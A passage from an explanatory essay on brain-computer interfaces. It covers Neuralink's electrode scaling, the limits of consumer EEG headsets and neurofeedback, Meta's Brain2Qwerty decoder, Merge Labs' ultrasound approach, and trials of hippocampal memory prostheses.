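Neuralink's hardware would have to grow enormously to record even a small part of the cortex. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording looked at five decades of experiments and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. Going from 1,000 to 1 million takes log₂ 1,000, or just under ten, doublings:

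9.97 × 7.4 years ≈ 74 years

Starting in 2026, that means about 2100. A million neurons would still be only one in 16,000 of those in the cortex.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The same growth takes 50 years if the doubling time is five years, and 20 years if it is two. The trend for electrodes isn't a fixed limit on recording neurons. In 2021 a team at Rockefeller University far exceeded it by using a microscope to record about a million neurons at once in mice. The method isn't a design for a human implant, because it needs a window in the skull and neurons that glow when active, and it is too slow to separate individual spikes.

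Companies have reasons to expect faster growth than Stevenson and Kording found. Most of the experiments behind that trend came from academic laboratories, which needed only enough neurons for a study and had no product to improve. Neuralink raised $650 million in 2025 and can use the methods of the chip industry, where adding a thousand contacts costs relatively little. It could also put several implants in one brain. At the rate Stevenson and Kording found, its planned step from about 1,000 electrodes to 3,000 would take almost 12 years. If the new implant reaches patients in 2027, three years after the first, the doubling time would be 1.9 years, and at that rate implants would reach a million electrodes in the early 2040s. This projection relies on a single step that Neuralink hasn't yet taken. It also counts installed electrodes, and Arbaugh's case shows that the number still working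 can be much lower.

Surgery may limit the number of electrodes more than chips do. At eight electrodes per thread, a million electrodes would need 125,000 threads, and the robot would take 52 hours to insert them at 1.5 seconds each. Engineers could fit more electrodes on each thread or insert many threads at once, but they would also have to limit tissue damage and heat from the electronics.

Neuralink's present uses require far fewer than a million electrodes. BrainGate's speech decoder works with 256, and Arbaugh matched the performance of a computer mouse with about 150. Adding electrodes should make such devices more reliable, but by less and less. To make a million worthwhile, engineers would have to decode something much richer than an attempted movement, or send information into the brain in a form it could use. The obstacle is working out what the signals mean.

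## Consumer EEG headsets

EEG headsets don't require surgery, which is the biggest obstacle to Neuralink's plans for healthy people. Shoppers could buy brain-reading toys more than a decade before Neuralink's first implant. In *Brain-Computer Interface Technologies in the Coming Decades*, Lance, Kerick and colleagues (2012) at the US Army Research Laboratory mention Mattel's Mindflex and a Star Wars game called the Force Trainer. They expected sensors to be hidden in clothing and brain interfaces to become a core technology of everyday life. This resembles the co-evolution argument, in which small purchases by healthy people lead step by step to a closer coupling with machines.

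### What a scalp electrode picks up

When a neuron receives signals from other neurons, small currents flow in and around it. Many of the larger cells in the cortex are side by side, so their currents add up when they receive input at the same time. A scalp electrode records this sum. Spikes are too brief to add up in the same way, so EEG misses most of the detail that an implanted array records.

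Dolan explains in *Scientists decode typed sentences from brain activity without surgery* that the skull dampens and blurs the brain's electrical currents. Two neighbouring patches of cortex can therefore produce almost the same pattern on the scalp. The muscles of the forehead, jaw and neck lie outside the skull, and their signals are often stronger than the brain's, so a toy that seems to respond to concentration may be picking up the muscle activity of a frown.

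Extra electrodes can't undo the blurring, because a new one placed between two others records nearly the same mixture. They can average out noise, but only noise that they don't share. If n electrodes each have noise of variance σ², and the noise in any two has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If the noise at any two electrodes has a correlation of 0.5, averaging four electrodes gives 21% less noise than using one, and averaging sixteen gives 27% less. No number of electrodes can cut the noise by more than 29% this way. Good software does better than plain averaging because it can detect a blink and subtract it, but each added electrode still helps less than the last. In Meta's magnetic recordings of people typing, half the sensors gave nearly full performance, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical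 implants*.

Repeating the measurement also helps, and *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) calls it essential for usable results from outside the skull. But it takes time. If the noise is independent between attempts, cutting it to a third requires nine attempts.

### The headsets people can buy

Laboratory EEG normally uses a cap of wet electrodes, which take a long time to set up and clean. *Brain Exercising Games With Consumer-Grade Single-Channel Electroencephalogram Neurofeedback* describes how NeuroSky, Emotiv and Muse made EEG easier to use with dry or semi-dry electrodes and a wireless connection. NeuroSky's MindWave has a single electrode on the forehead. Muse, a headband sold mainly for meditation, has a few electrodes, and Emotiv's EPOC X has 14 spread over the head.

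More recent products put the electrodes in headphones or earphones. Neurable's headphones, for example, have sensors in the ear cushions and estimate how well the wearer is concentrating. The design is sensible because people already wear headphones for hours. But the ears are close to the jaw muscles and far from the part of the motor cortex that controls the hands, so the design makes EEG more comfortable but doesn't improve the signal.

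In *Comparison of Medical and Consumer Wireless EEG Systems* (2017), Ratti, Waninger and colleagues tested a MindWave and a Muse against two medical systems. They recorded five healthy people at rest on two visits and compared the devices at the only position where all four had an electrode. The MindWave's signal resembled those of the medical systems. The Muse showed extra power across the whole frequency range and varied most between visits. The sample was small, and some of the researchers worked for the companies that make the medical systems.

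Emotiv's devices have done better. *A validation of Emotiv EPOC Flex saline for EEG and ERP research* (Williams, McArthur and colleagues, 2020) compared simultaneous recordings from an Emotiv and a laboratory system, using 16 channels and five standard tasks. *Traditional Machine Learning Outperforms EEGNet for Consumer-Grade EEG Emotion Recognition* reports that the signal-to-noise ratios did not differ significantly. The EPOC Flex uses sensors soaked in salt water, which makes it less convenient than a dry headset.

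*Comparing aperiodic activity in consumer-grade and research-grade EEG* tested the EPOC X on children and compared the results with earlier laboratory recordings. The headset measured the smooth background of the EEG spectrum about as reliably as the laboratory equipment did, but it added some false activity at 30 to 35 cycles a second. Only a small majority of the children found it comfortable.

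A headset that measures average brain activity well in a quiet room may fail to recognise a single command from someone walking down the street. Movement, changing contact with the skin and electrical interference make the signal worse outside the laboratory. The review *Past, Present, and Future of EEG-Based BCI Applications* describes a comparison in which cheap headsets had poorer signals for one of the main methods of controlling a computer.

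Cheap EEG headsets may prove more useful in medicine. *A scoping review on the use of consumer-grade EEG devices for research* describes a study that used a Muse headset to identify patients with a blocked large blood vessel, a sign of acute stroke.

### Typing by looking at letters

That control method uses the steady-state visual response. Each key on a screen flickers at its own rate, and when the user looks at a key that flickers 12 times a second, her visual cortex produces a rhythm at the same rate. The software detects the rhythm and types the letter. The other common method is the flashing-letter speller described earlier, called a P300 speller after the brain response it detects. That response is faint, so the software usually has to average the responses to several flashes for each letter.

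The best flicker spellers reach about 10 words a minute, according to Renton, Mattingley and Painter (2019) in *Optimising non-invasive brain-computer interface systems for free communication between naïve human participants*. They point out that experienced users usually set these records by typing a single phrase repeatedly. Someone composing a message while staring at flickering keys may be slower.

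The phone and speech speeds in the table below come from *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*. The P300 row is for the speller from the earlier worked example. All rates assume one bit per character and six characters per word, and ignore errors.

| Method | Speed | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| P300 speller | 5 characters a minute | 0.1 |
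| Best flicker spellers | 10 words a minute | 1.0 |
| Phone keyboard | 115 characters a minute | 1.9 |
| Advanced typist | 120 words a minute | 12 |
| Speech | 90–170 words a minute | 9–17 |

Wolpaw's formula would give the best flicker spellers 5.2 bits a second, assuming 36 symbols and no errors.

Both methods also depend on the user looking at the letter she wants, and an eye-tracking camera could get much the same information without touching her head. A user whose hands are busy can dictate instead.

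People can send commands without looking at anything by imagining moving a hand or foot, but this works even less well. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a public benchmark in which software picked the right one of four imagined movements 43.3% of the time. By Wolpaw's formula, that is 0.11 bits per attempt.

Lance and colleagues gave a reason why healthy people do so much better with a mouse or their voice than with a brain interface. The cortex normally sets the goal of a movement and leaves much of the fine control to the brainstem and spinal cord. An interface that takes moment-to-moment commands from the cortex bypasses this fine control, which a healthy person still has.

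### Neurofeedback and placebo effects

Some companies market headsets for improving the brain rather than reading commands from it. In neurofeedback, a game or sound responds to the user's EEG while the user tries to change the signal. If this improved a healthy person's attention or memory, it would count as cognitive enhancement.

Any such programme also gives people practice, encouragement and a reason to expect improvement. To separate these from the effect of the feedback, researchers give some participants a sham version. Wang, Hui and colleagues did this with 48 children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in *A double‐blind randomized controlled trial of personalized upper‐alpha neurofeedback in children* (2026). Each child watched an aeroplane that flew forward when one band of brain rhythms grew stronger relative to slower ones, but in the sham group a recording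 from another child moved the plane. The children trained for eight one-hour sessions, and neither their parents nor the staff could reliably guess which version each child had received.

About 81% of the children with real feedback learned to change their brain rhythms, compared with 36% of the sham group. But parents reported large improvements in symptoms in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The children with real feedback did get faster at a reaction-time test and at putting pegs in holes with the weaker hand. The trial was too small to reliably detect anything but a large benefit for symptoms, so a moderate one remains possible. It also used laboratory equipment, so a cheap headset would probably do no better.

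The wider literature supports this. *Neurotherapeutics for Attention Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* covers more than ten meta-analyses, and the estimated benefit fell by more than half from the first to the latest. *Transdiagnostic EEG Signatures in ASD and ADHD* reports that the improvement in symptoms is no longer statistically significant when analysts count only ratings from people who probably didn't know which treatment a child had received.

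Chiu, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Surface electroencephalographic neurofeedback improves sustained attention in ADHD*, reach a more favourable conclusion from randomised trials. Both findings can be true, because someone can do better on an attention test without behaving differently at home, and because a randomised trial can lack a sham group.

Wang and colleagues cite studies that link this kind of training to better performance on mental tasks in healthy people. A buyer needs to know whether a headset improves her memory or attention more than a sham headset would, and whether the gain carries over to her work. Comparing test scores from before and after training isn't enough to show this, because people tend to do better the second time even without training.

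### Meta's Brain2Qwerty

Meta has produced the most accurate sentence decoder that works from outside the skull. For the first version of Brain2Qwerty, Lévy and colleagues showed Spanish sentences to 35 volunteers, who then typed them from memory without seeing the text. Some wore EEG caps, and others sat in a magnetoencephalography (MEG) scanner, which detects the tiny magnetic fields that active neurons produce. Bone hardly distorts these fields, so MEG gives a sharper signal than EEG.

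A neural network took half a second of brain activity around each keystroke and estimated which key the volunteer had pressed. A second network refined the guesses using the rest of the sentence, and a language model corrected the spelling. In the 2025 preprint, the system got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. The Decoder reports error rates of 29% and 65% for the version published later in *Nature Neuroscience*. The best MEG participant had an error rate of 18%, according to Dolan, while the best EEG participant in the preprint had 61%.

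The system mostly detects finger movements. Its wrong letters tended to be close to the correct ones on the keyboard. It also needed the exact time of each keypress, and it couldn't produce any text until the sentence was finished. The volunteers typed 152 characters a minute and got about 4% of them wrong, so the keyboard recorded the text far better than the scanner did.

The language model helped most with predictable text. It recovered one sentence perfectly even though the volunteer had mistyped most of the words. But the decoder did no better than chance on the rarest letters. To say something new, a person would often need words missing from the decoder's training data, and without the language model the decoder got 68% of the characters in such words wrong.

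*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version that doesn't need the timing of the keystrokes. Nine volunteers typed 22,000 sentences, each spending ten hours in the scanner. The system got 39% of words wrong on average and 22% for the best participant. Implants can achieve error rates below 2% for typing.

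Its large language model reduced word errors but increased character errors. The Decoder reports that 31% of characters were wrong, compared with 28% before any language model was applied. As with BrainGate's speech decoder, the mistakes can read like normal sentences. For example, the model turned "cars are not allowed on this road" into "had she not fallen down the stairs".

Accuracy improves with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each further gain takes more recording time than the last. BrainGate's decoding improved in a similar way with the number of electrodes. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) suggests that more data alone could narrow the gap with implants, and says the system can decode in real time. The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) and The Decoder both dispute the real-time claim. The Next Web also points out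 that the scanner fills a room, and that the system learns from typing, which its intended users can't do.

Smaller MEG sensors that work at room temperature may solve part of the problem, though they usually still need a magnetically shielded room. The second version used only MEG, so this progress does little to improve EEG headsets.

### Whether headsets have started the gradual path

Healthy people buy headsets, as the co-evolution argument predicts. But headsets are much worse than a keyboard, a phone or a voice for sending commands. People buy them to play, meditate or track their concentration, and none of these uses gives them much reason to want a closer link to a computer.

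Lance and colleagues saw more promise in using the headset to supply information that the user's hands don't. For example, someone might watch a robotic arm reach for a door handle, and her brain might register a mistake before she could say anything. The software would detect the response and try a different grip. This needs very little bandwidth and leaves her hands free.

They also suggested that some early applications could manage with an accuracy of 80%. Suppose a robot makes 100 movements and gets five wrong. A detector that is right 80% of the time would catch four of the mistakes, but it would also raise 19 false alarms. That would be intolerable in a robot that stopped at every alarm. False alarms matter less for headphones that suggest a break, because the wearer can ignore the suggestion.

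## Merge Labs and high-bandwidth interfaces without implanted electrodes

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his 2017 blog post *The Merge* that most guesses in Silicon Valley about when people and machines would merge fell between 2025 and 2075. These included guesses about when AI or a genetically enhanced species would overtake people instead. Altman himself thought the merge had already begun and would be gradual, but would probably happen "sooner than most people think".

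His evidence was that phones tell people what to do, social media feeds affect how they feel, and search engines shape what they think. People then improve the algorithms, a loop he called co-evolution. He also complained that he had become addicted to the internet and had struggled to stop. His examples show that software influences people, but not that people and software think better together. He counted becoming "really close friends with a chatbot" as a possible merge, although that needs no neural interface.

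Altman wanted a merge because he expected two species that both sought dominance to come into conflict, and thought it safer for everyone to be on one team. A fast connection wouldn't by itself put a person and an AI on one team, since the AI could exchange data with the person's brain and still pursue different goals. Altman expected the merge soon because computing hardware and the number of people working on AI were growing exponentially. Like Kurzweil's trend in the price of computing, this growth is a better reason to expect powerful AI than to expect brain interfaces.

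In his later writing, Altman expects advanced AI to arrive before people merge with machines. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He suggested that by 2035 a rapid series of discoveries might include "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces", and that some people would then choose to plug in.

### What Merge Labs has announced

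Altman also co-founded Merge Labs, which announced itself on 15 January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding from investors including OpenAI, Bain Capital and the video game developer Gabe Newell. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes Altman as a co-founder "in a personal capacity", and he sits on Merge's board. OpenAI's praise for the company is therefore not independent. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* reports that the size of OpenAI's share is unknown.

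Merge's stated mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". OpenAI plans to work with Merge on scientific AI models, and expects AI to help interpret users' intent from weak, noisy signals. Merge says it will use molecules instead of electrodes, send and receive information with methods such as ultrasound, and "avoid implants into brain tissue", according to a statement quoted in Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026).

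That wording does not rule out surgery. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, the first device might sit on the dura, as NEO's sensors do, and an external device might follow one day. A device on the dura puts no electrodes in the brain, but a surgeon still has to open the skull to place it.

Merge says it is thinking "in decades rather than years". Another co-founder, Alex Blania, told Core Memory that the project still carries a lot of scientific risk. He became interested in interfaces while thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he thought might arrive very soon. He wants a device that helps people use AGI to understand more and be more creative. If both estimates are right, very capable AI will exist long before Merge's product does, and the product will help people adapt to it.

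### From blood flow to a command

The technique that Merge is starting from, functional ultrasound, doesn't detect the electrical activity of neurons. It works through the blood supply:

1. A probe sends pulses of high-frequency sound into the brain and records the echoes.
2. Software removes the echoes from tissue that stays still, which leaves those from moving red blood cells. It uses them to map how much blood is flowing through each small region.
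3. When neurons in a region become more active, nearby vessels widen and deliver more blood, so the map changes.
4. A decoder learns which changes accompany a particular intention, such as moving a hand to the left.

An implanted array's electrodes go only a few millimetres into the brain, whereas ultrasound can travel many centimetres and return. Sumner Norman, one of Merge's founders, calls the brain "the everything interface" and argues that a device covering only one part of it can't do enough.

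The drawback of functional ultrasound is that it is slow. Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, writes that the scanner can produce an image every 200 to 500 milliseconds, but that the blood takes one to two seconds to respond. A faster scanner would take more images of that response but would not shorten the delay.

If a user chooses among eight equally likely options every two seconds and the decoder never errs, Wolpaw's formula gives 1.5 bits a second. To reach Zheng and Meister's ten bits a second at the same pace, the decoder would have to distinguish about a million (2²⁰) options. Two seconds is a realistic pace for a signal this slow, though choices can come faster because software can partly separate overlapping responses.

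The delay also rules out some methods that work well with electrodes. Every 80 milliseconds, BrainGate's speech decoder estimates which sound the user is attempting, so it makes 25 estimates in two seconds. Blood flow would blur the signals behind those estimates together. An ultrasound speech decoder would have to decode something that changes more slowly, such as the meaning of a phrase. The delay would also make a cursor hard to steer, because the user would see each correction late.

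A two-second delay matters less for an idea that R&D World attributes to Altman, in which someone thinks of a question and ChatGPT answers it, because people can tolerate that wait. But the interface would have to work better than typing or whispering the question to a phone.

### How many neurons share a pixel

According to the Chen Institute, functional ultrasound can resolve details about 100 micrometres across, while a single neuron is about 10. If the cortex has a volume of about half a litre, its 16 billion neurons average 32,000 per cubic millimetre, so a cube 100 micrometres on each side contains about 32. The scanner gives one reading for the whole group, and a blood vessel may also respond to neurons outside the cube.

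This is still far sharper than EEG, but it is hard to achieve in a headset, mainly because of the skull. Bone absorbs and scatters sound, which has to pass through it twice. Sound also travels faster in bone than in soft tissue, and skull thickness varies, so parts of the same echo arrive at the wrong times and blur the image.

Higher frequencies give sharper images but lose more of their energy in bone. Ordinary ultrasound can't separate two objects closer than about one wavelength, which is the speed of sound divided by its frequency. Sound travels through soft tissue at about 1,540 metres a second, so a wavelength of 100 micrometres requires a frequency of about 15 megahertz. Doctors who examine blood flow through an adult's skull commonly use about 2 megahertz, which gives

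1,540 m/s ÷ 2,000,000 cycles/s = 0.77 mm

A cube of that size contains almost 15,000 neurons. Better processing can correct some of the distortion, but a wearable scanner at this frequency would normally detect activity in groups of neurons hundreds of times larger than those a scanner inside the skull could detect.

A slow signal from many neurons can still reveal much more than the direction of a cursor. Researchers have used functional MRI, which also measures changes in blood supply, to reconstruct recognisable versions of pictures that people were looking at. But the researchers had chosen those pictures, which are easier to decode than an idea that someone wants to express.

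### Proteins that report on neurons

Merge hopes to get a better signal by having neurons make a protein that ultrasound can detect. Mikhail Shapiro, a co-founder whose laboratory at Caltech developed much of the early technology, compares this to the fluorescent proteins that let biologists watch cells under a microscope. One candidate is gas vesicles, hollow protein shells that some microbes use to float. They reflect sound strongly because the gas inside differs so much from the surrounding tissue.

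A protein that merely reflects sound shows which cells contain it. To show when a neuron is active, the protein must change how it reflects sound when the neuron fires, for example by responding to the calcium that enters the cell. This would avoid the delay before blood arrives, though the protein would also take time to respond.

The protein alone wouldn't let the scanner pick out single neurons, because each pixel would still combine the echoes of every neuron in its cube. Engineers could get around this by giving the protein to only a few cells. If a cube held 32 neurons, labelling about one neuron in 32 would give an average of one labelled neuron per cube. At the coarser resolution of the 2-megahertz example, it would be one in 15,000. The scanner would then provide more information about each labelled neuron, but would cover far fewer neurons.

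Merge's founders have not said how they would get the protein into neurons, and Core Memory assumes they would use gene therapy. A harmless virus or some other carrier would have to bring the genetic instructions past the barrier that keeps most large molecules in the blood out of the brain, or a surgeon would have to inject the carrier into the brain. The carrier would have to reach enough of the right cells, and those cells would have to make the right amount of protein for years without provoking an immune response. According to Core Memory, no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a large enough dose for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars.

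For a healthy customer, having to add genes to her neurons undermines much of the appeal of avoiding surgery. She probably couldn't remove the genes if she stopped using the headset. Regulators would want years of safety data, and switching to an improved version of the protein they encode might require a second treatment.

Gene delivery could also make neurons easier to control with ultrasound. Rice (2025), in *Sonogenetics Offers Promise to Startup Neurotech Firms*, describes how focused sound can activate cells given suitable genes, and suggests that Merge may be working on this. According to Zhang, systems that both read and stimulate the brain with ultrasound are at the proof-of-concept stage, and the safety of long-term exposure is unclear. Bostrom's objection would apply even to a safe system, because its designers would still need to know which pattern of brain activity represents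 the fact they want to send.

Subsense, another Californian company, wants to use nanoparticles to make a two-way interface without surgery. Fortune reported in September 2026 that it had been joined by Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that nanotechnology will connect brains to the cloud. According to Neurotech Reports' *Subsense Looks to Nanoparticles as Unique BCI Approach* (2025), the company had raised $17 million in a round led by its co-founder Artem Sokolov's investment firm. Particles might be easier to clear from the body than genes, but they too have to reach the right neurons, stay there and produce a signal strong enough to detect through bone.

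### Results so far

The best demonstration of a real-time ultrasound interface comes from monkeys. In a 2023 Caltech study, with Norman and Whitney Griggs as first authors, the animals controlled a computer by planning movements towards eight targets in a circle. Caltech reports average errors of less than 40 degrees. Neighbouring targets were 45 degrees apart and random guessing would have given an average error of 90 degrees, so the decoder found the general direction but wasn't precise. It also didn't need recalibrating each day, an advantage over many electrode systems.

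The most informative test in people used a replacement for part of the skull. In 2024, Claire Rabut and colleagues, including Norman and Shapiro, reported on one patient who needed reconstructive surgery after a head injury. They fitted a plastic window that lets ultrasound through, then recorded the patient's brain activity during a connect-the-dots game on a screen and while the patient strummed a guitar. From the recordings, they could decode when the patient was doing the dots task. The patient was awake and outside an operating theatre, but wasn't using the scanner to communicate.

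Norman and a fellow researcher, Tyson Aflalo, founded the non-profit Forest Neurotech with the engineer Will Biederman in 2023. Merge began as a project inside Forest, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Forest's scanner, the Forest 1, is smaller than a key fob. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) reports that Forest worked with medical centres in Los Angeles and detected brain signals related to hearing in people with head injuries. Like the guitar test, this work measured brain responses without patients sending any message.

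The strongest result through an intact adult skull is an image of blood vessels. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain*, published in June 2026, presents what the company believes is the most detailed image yet of the vessels in a living human brain. Aleph infused tiny gas bubbles into the person's blood for four minutes. Each bubble appears as a blur about one wavelength wide, but software can locate the centre of the blur much more precisely. Aleph combined millions of these positions as the bubbles moved, which let it map details smaller than a wavelength.

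Aleph says its resolution is 100 times that of a comparable CT scan by volume, which is only about 4.6 times finer in each direction. It has released the data and software, so other researchers can check this claim. But each image takes four minutes to build up, which is too slow to follow a thought, and people wouldn't want an infusion every time they used a computer.

Aleph wants to measure blood flow without bubbles, but admits that this is harder because red blood cells reflect far less sound. The technique for getting past the wavelength limit also requires bubbles. The company says standard processing discards about 99.9% of the data from the probe, and it hopes to use machine learning to find useful signals in the discarded data. It may well find some, though much of that data could be redundant or noise.

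Biederman left to found Bridge Neurotech, which announced $13.5 million in funding and plans for a wearable device in October 2026. During his doctorate he had developed the chip that Neuralink used in its first implants, and he now argues that "nobody really wants a hole in the head". Constantin (2026), in *Bridge Neurotech raises $13.5M to read brains with ultrasound, no implant*, reports that the company was recruiting for its first human study, in which volunteers would do simple tasks while the device measured their brain activity.

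The study is open to healthy adults and to people with certain plastic skull implants. If both groups do the same tasks, Bridge can estimate how much of the signal is lost in bone. A successful result would show that the device detects brain activity through the skull, but not that anyone can use it to communicate.

None of this human work with ultrasound has achieved restoration, the first step towards merging. The monkey experiment is closer to a working interface than anything yet done through a healthy person's skull.

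### Do medical markets lead to enhancement?

Merge will begin with medical trials, like its rivals, and hopes to reach healthy people later. Some supporters of radical enhancement doubt that the medical market will lead to one for healthy people. A paralysed patient needs a device that decodes a small set of movements or speech sounds. Software can do that with signals from a few hundred or a few thousand electrodes in a well-understood part of the brain. Once the device works, a company has little reason to add more electrodes, which would raise costs, damage more tissue and make approval harder.

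According to this argument, expanding someone's working memory or joining two minds might need hundreds of millions of connections, roughly the number of nerve fibres that join the two halves of the brain. Such an implant would probably need optical cables, an outside power supply and a way to remove heat. Regulators would be unlikely to approve cables and cooling pipes coming out of a patient's head when a much simpler device could restore her speech.

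NEO and BrainGate's speech decoder, which both work with few electrodes, mostly support this. The figure of hundreds of millions is much less certain, because nobody has built such a link or shown that a smaller one would fail. A device that improved attention might need only a few electrodes in the right place. The argument therefore applies mainly to the most ambitious forms of merging.

Norman replies that restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum", because technology that restores a function can later create a new one. Ultrasound chips are an example of how this could work. Scanners used to cost more than $100,000 and needed a cart full of electronics. Butterfly Network put the technology on a chip and sold it to doctors as a handheld whole-body scanner. Forest built its device with Butterfly's technology, Aleph uses the same kind of chip, and Bridge Neurotech has signed an agreement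 with Butterfly that includes licence payments and hardware purchases. None of the three had to pay for the chip's original development.

Other medical conditions may create demand for devices that cover more of the brain than those for paralysis. Much of Forest's work has concerned mental illness, which involves many brain regions, and treating it might justify a device that can both monitor and stimulate those regions. Companies developing gene therapies for brain diseases also have a reason to make the therapies spread further through the brain. Merge could benefit from that research even if no patient ever needed its interface.

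But shared parts cover only some of the device's cost. Doctors had good reasons to buy a cheaper ultrasound scanner, while no disease obviously requires a link to hundreds of millions of neurons, so someone would have to fund the rest of the development for the sake of enhancement. Merge openly aims at enhancement and has raised $252 million from investors, which is enough for several years of research but probably not for decades of work followed by clinical trials.

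## Memory implants

A memory implant stimulates the brain while someone is trying to learn, so it acts directly on a mental function, unlike implants for movement or speech. If it helped people with normal memories remember more, it would be the first implant to reach the third step towards merging, which is better thinking.

Researchers have tried two main approaches, both funded by the US military research agency DARPA. Theodore Berger, Sam Deadwyler, Robert Hampson and Dong Song try to reproduce the signals that the brain's memory circuits send when working well. Michael Kahana's group at the University of Pennsylvania watches for moments when the brain is likely to fail to learn something and then delivers a short burst of current.

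### Predicting the next signal

The hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe on each side of the brain, is essential for forming new memories of events. Neurons in one part, CA3, send signals to the next part, CA1. According to the 2026 review *Advances in neuroprostheses*, CA1 combines these signals with others and passes the result to the rest of the brain. If an injury breaks this pathway, a computer might bypass the damage by recording from CA3 and stimulating CA1.

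*Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* points out that most prostheses connect the brain to something outside it, such as a sound or a robotic arm. This one has brain signals at both ends, so it has to translate one into the other:

1. The patient does a memory task while electrodes record spikes in CA3 and CA1.
2. The researchers fit a model that predicts the firing in CA1 from the firing in CA3 when the patient remembers correctly.
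3. In a later session, the patient sees new pictures. As each one appears, electrodes deliver weak pulses to CA1 in the pattern that the model predicts for successful learning.

In simplified form, the model estimates the chance that a CA1 neuron fires at time t as

P(t) = f[b + Σ kᵢ(τ) xᵢ(t − τ) + pair terms]

Here xᵢ(t − τ) is 1 if CA3 neuron i fired τ milliseconds earlier and 0 if it didn't, and kᵢ(τ) is the effect of such a spike. The sum covers every recorded CA3 neuron and every recent delay. The constant b sets the background rate, and f turns the total into a probability. The pair terms allow two spikes close together to have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects.

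The researchers don't need to know what these patterns mean, because the model learns the translation from the patient's own brain. This partly answers the objection that nobody knows the format in which the brain stores knowledge. But the patient still has to look at the picture. The device helps her remember what she has seen, and can't give her a fact she has never come across.

The model also needs recordings of successful learning. Roeder, Riley and colleagues acknowledge in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory* (2022) that someone with badly damaged memory may have no normal activity left to record. They therefore developed a second method, which calculates one fixed stimulation pattern for each category of picture, such as animals or tools, and delivers it regardless of CA3's current activity.

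### Trials of the hippocampal prosthesis

After more than 20 years of work on animals, the team tried the first method on eight people with epilepsy. Doctors had already put electrodes in their brains to find where their seizures began. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018) call the system a proof of concept.

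Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) describes the two tests. In one, patients saw a simple image and, after a short delay, picked it out from four or five. Stimulation improved their scores by 37% over baseline. In the other, they tried to recognise photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and stimulation improved their scores by 35%. These are relative gains, so someone who normally got half the answers right would rise to about 68%.

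The 2022 study covered 25 patients from the same programme. Each patient saw some pictures with stimulation in the model's pattern, some with stimulation in a wrong pattern (random or from another category) and some with no stimulation. At least 15 minutes later, the patients rated how familiar the pictures looked. The table gives the average share they recognised correctly.

| Patients | Number | No stimulation | Model's pattern | Wrong pattern |
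|---|---|---|---|---|
| No head injury | 11 | 70.6% | 81.1% | 71.9% |
| Repeated or milder head injuries | 7 | 65.1% | 75.4% | 61.8% |
| Serious head injury | 7 | 70.6% | 80.5% | 60.2% |

The wrong pattern gave no similar benefit, which suggests that the pattern matters, not just the current. Patients remembered about ten more pictures in every hundred with the model's pattern. Roeder and colleagues conclude that injured patients benefited more than the others, but in these combined figures all three groups gained almost the same amount.

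The researchers also dropped buildings from the fixed-pattern results because, in an early analysis, the fixed pattern for buildings had made memory worse. They had a reason, since the category mixed houses with bridges and arenas, but removing it after seeing that it did badly made the average result look better.

In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) kept buildings as a picture category. They tested the fixed stimulation patterns in 14 patients, 12 of whom had also been in the 2022 study, and compared memory for pictures with and without stimulation in 67 combinations of patient and category. Memory improved significantly in nine combinations and worsened significantly in five. With all categories combined, memory improved in three patients and worsened in four.

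If stimulation had no effect and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false positive, 67 comparisons would produce about three significant results. The study found 14, so stimulation probably had some effect. But each patient saw only about seven stimulated pictures per category, and the researchers estimated their statistical power at about 10%. With so little data, the significant results are likely to exaggerate the size of the effect.

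Nearly all the improvements came from patients with impaired memories and stimulation on both sides of the brain. Five of these six patients improved in at least one category, compared with none of the four patients with intact memories and stimulation on both sides. This is only weak evidence that the method can't help people with normal memories. Even if it worked in all 20 combinations of patient and category in the intact group, a test with 10% power would have a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of missing every improvement.

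### Catching lapses in learning

Kahana's group stimulates the temporal cortex without trying to imitate the brain's signals. In *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018) tested 25 epilepsy patients. The patients studied lists of 12 common nouns, each shown on screen for 1.6 seconds. After 20 seconds of arithmetic, they had 30 seconds to say as many of the words as they could.

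In the first few sessions, the researchers only recorded brain activity. They trained a classifier for each patient to tell activity that preceded successful recall from activity that preceded forgetting. Words that patients later remembered tended to come with more high-frequency activity and less low-frequency activity across much of the brain. In later sessions, the classifier estimated the chance of recall for each word as the patient studied it. If the estimate fell below 0.5, the system stimulated the brain for half a second.

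On half the lists, the system made the same estimates but never stimulated, so the researchers could compare stimulated words with words that would have triggered stimulation. Without this control, an apparent gain might come from the patient recovering from a lapse.

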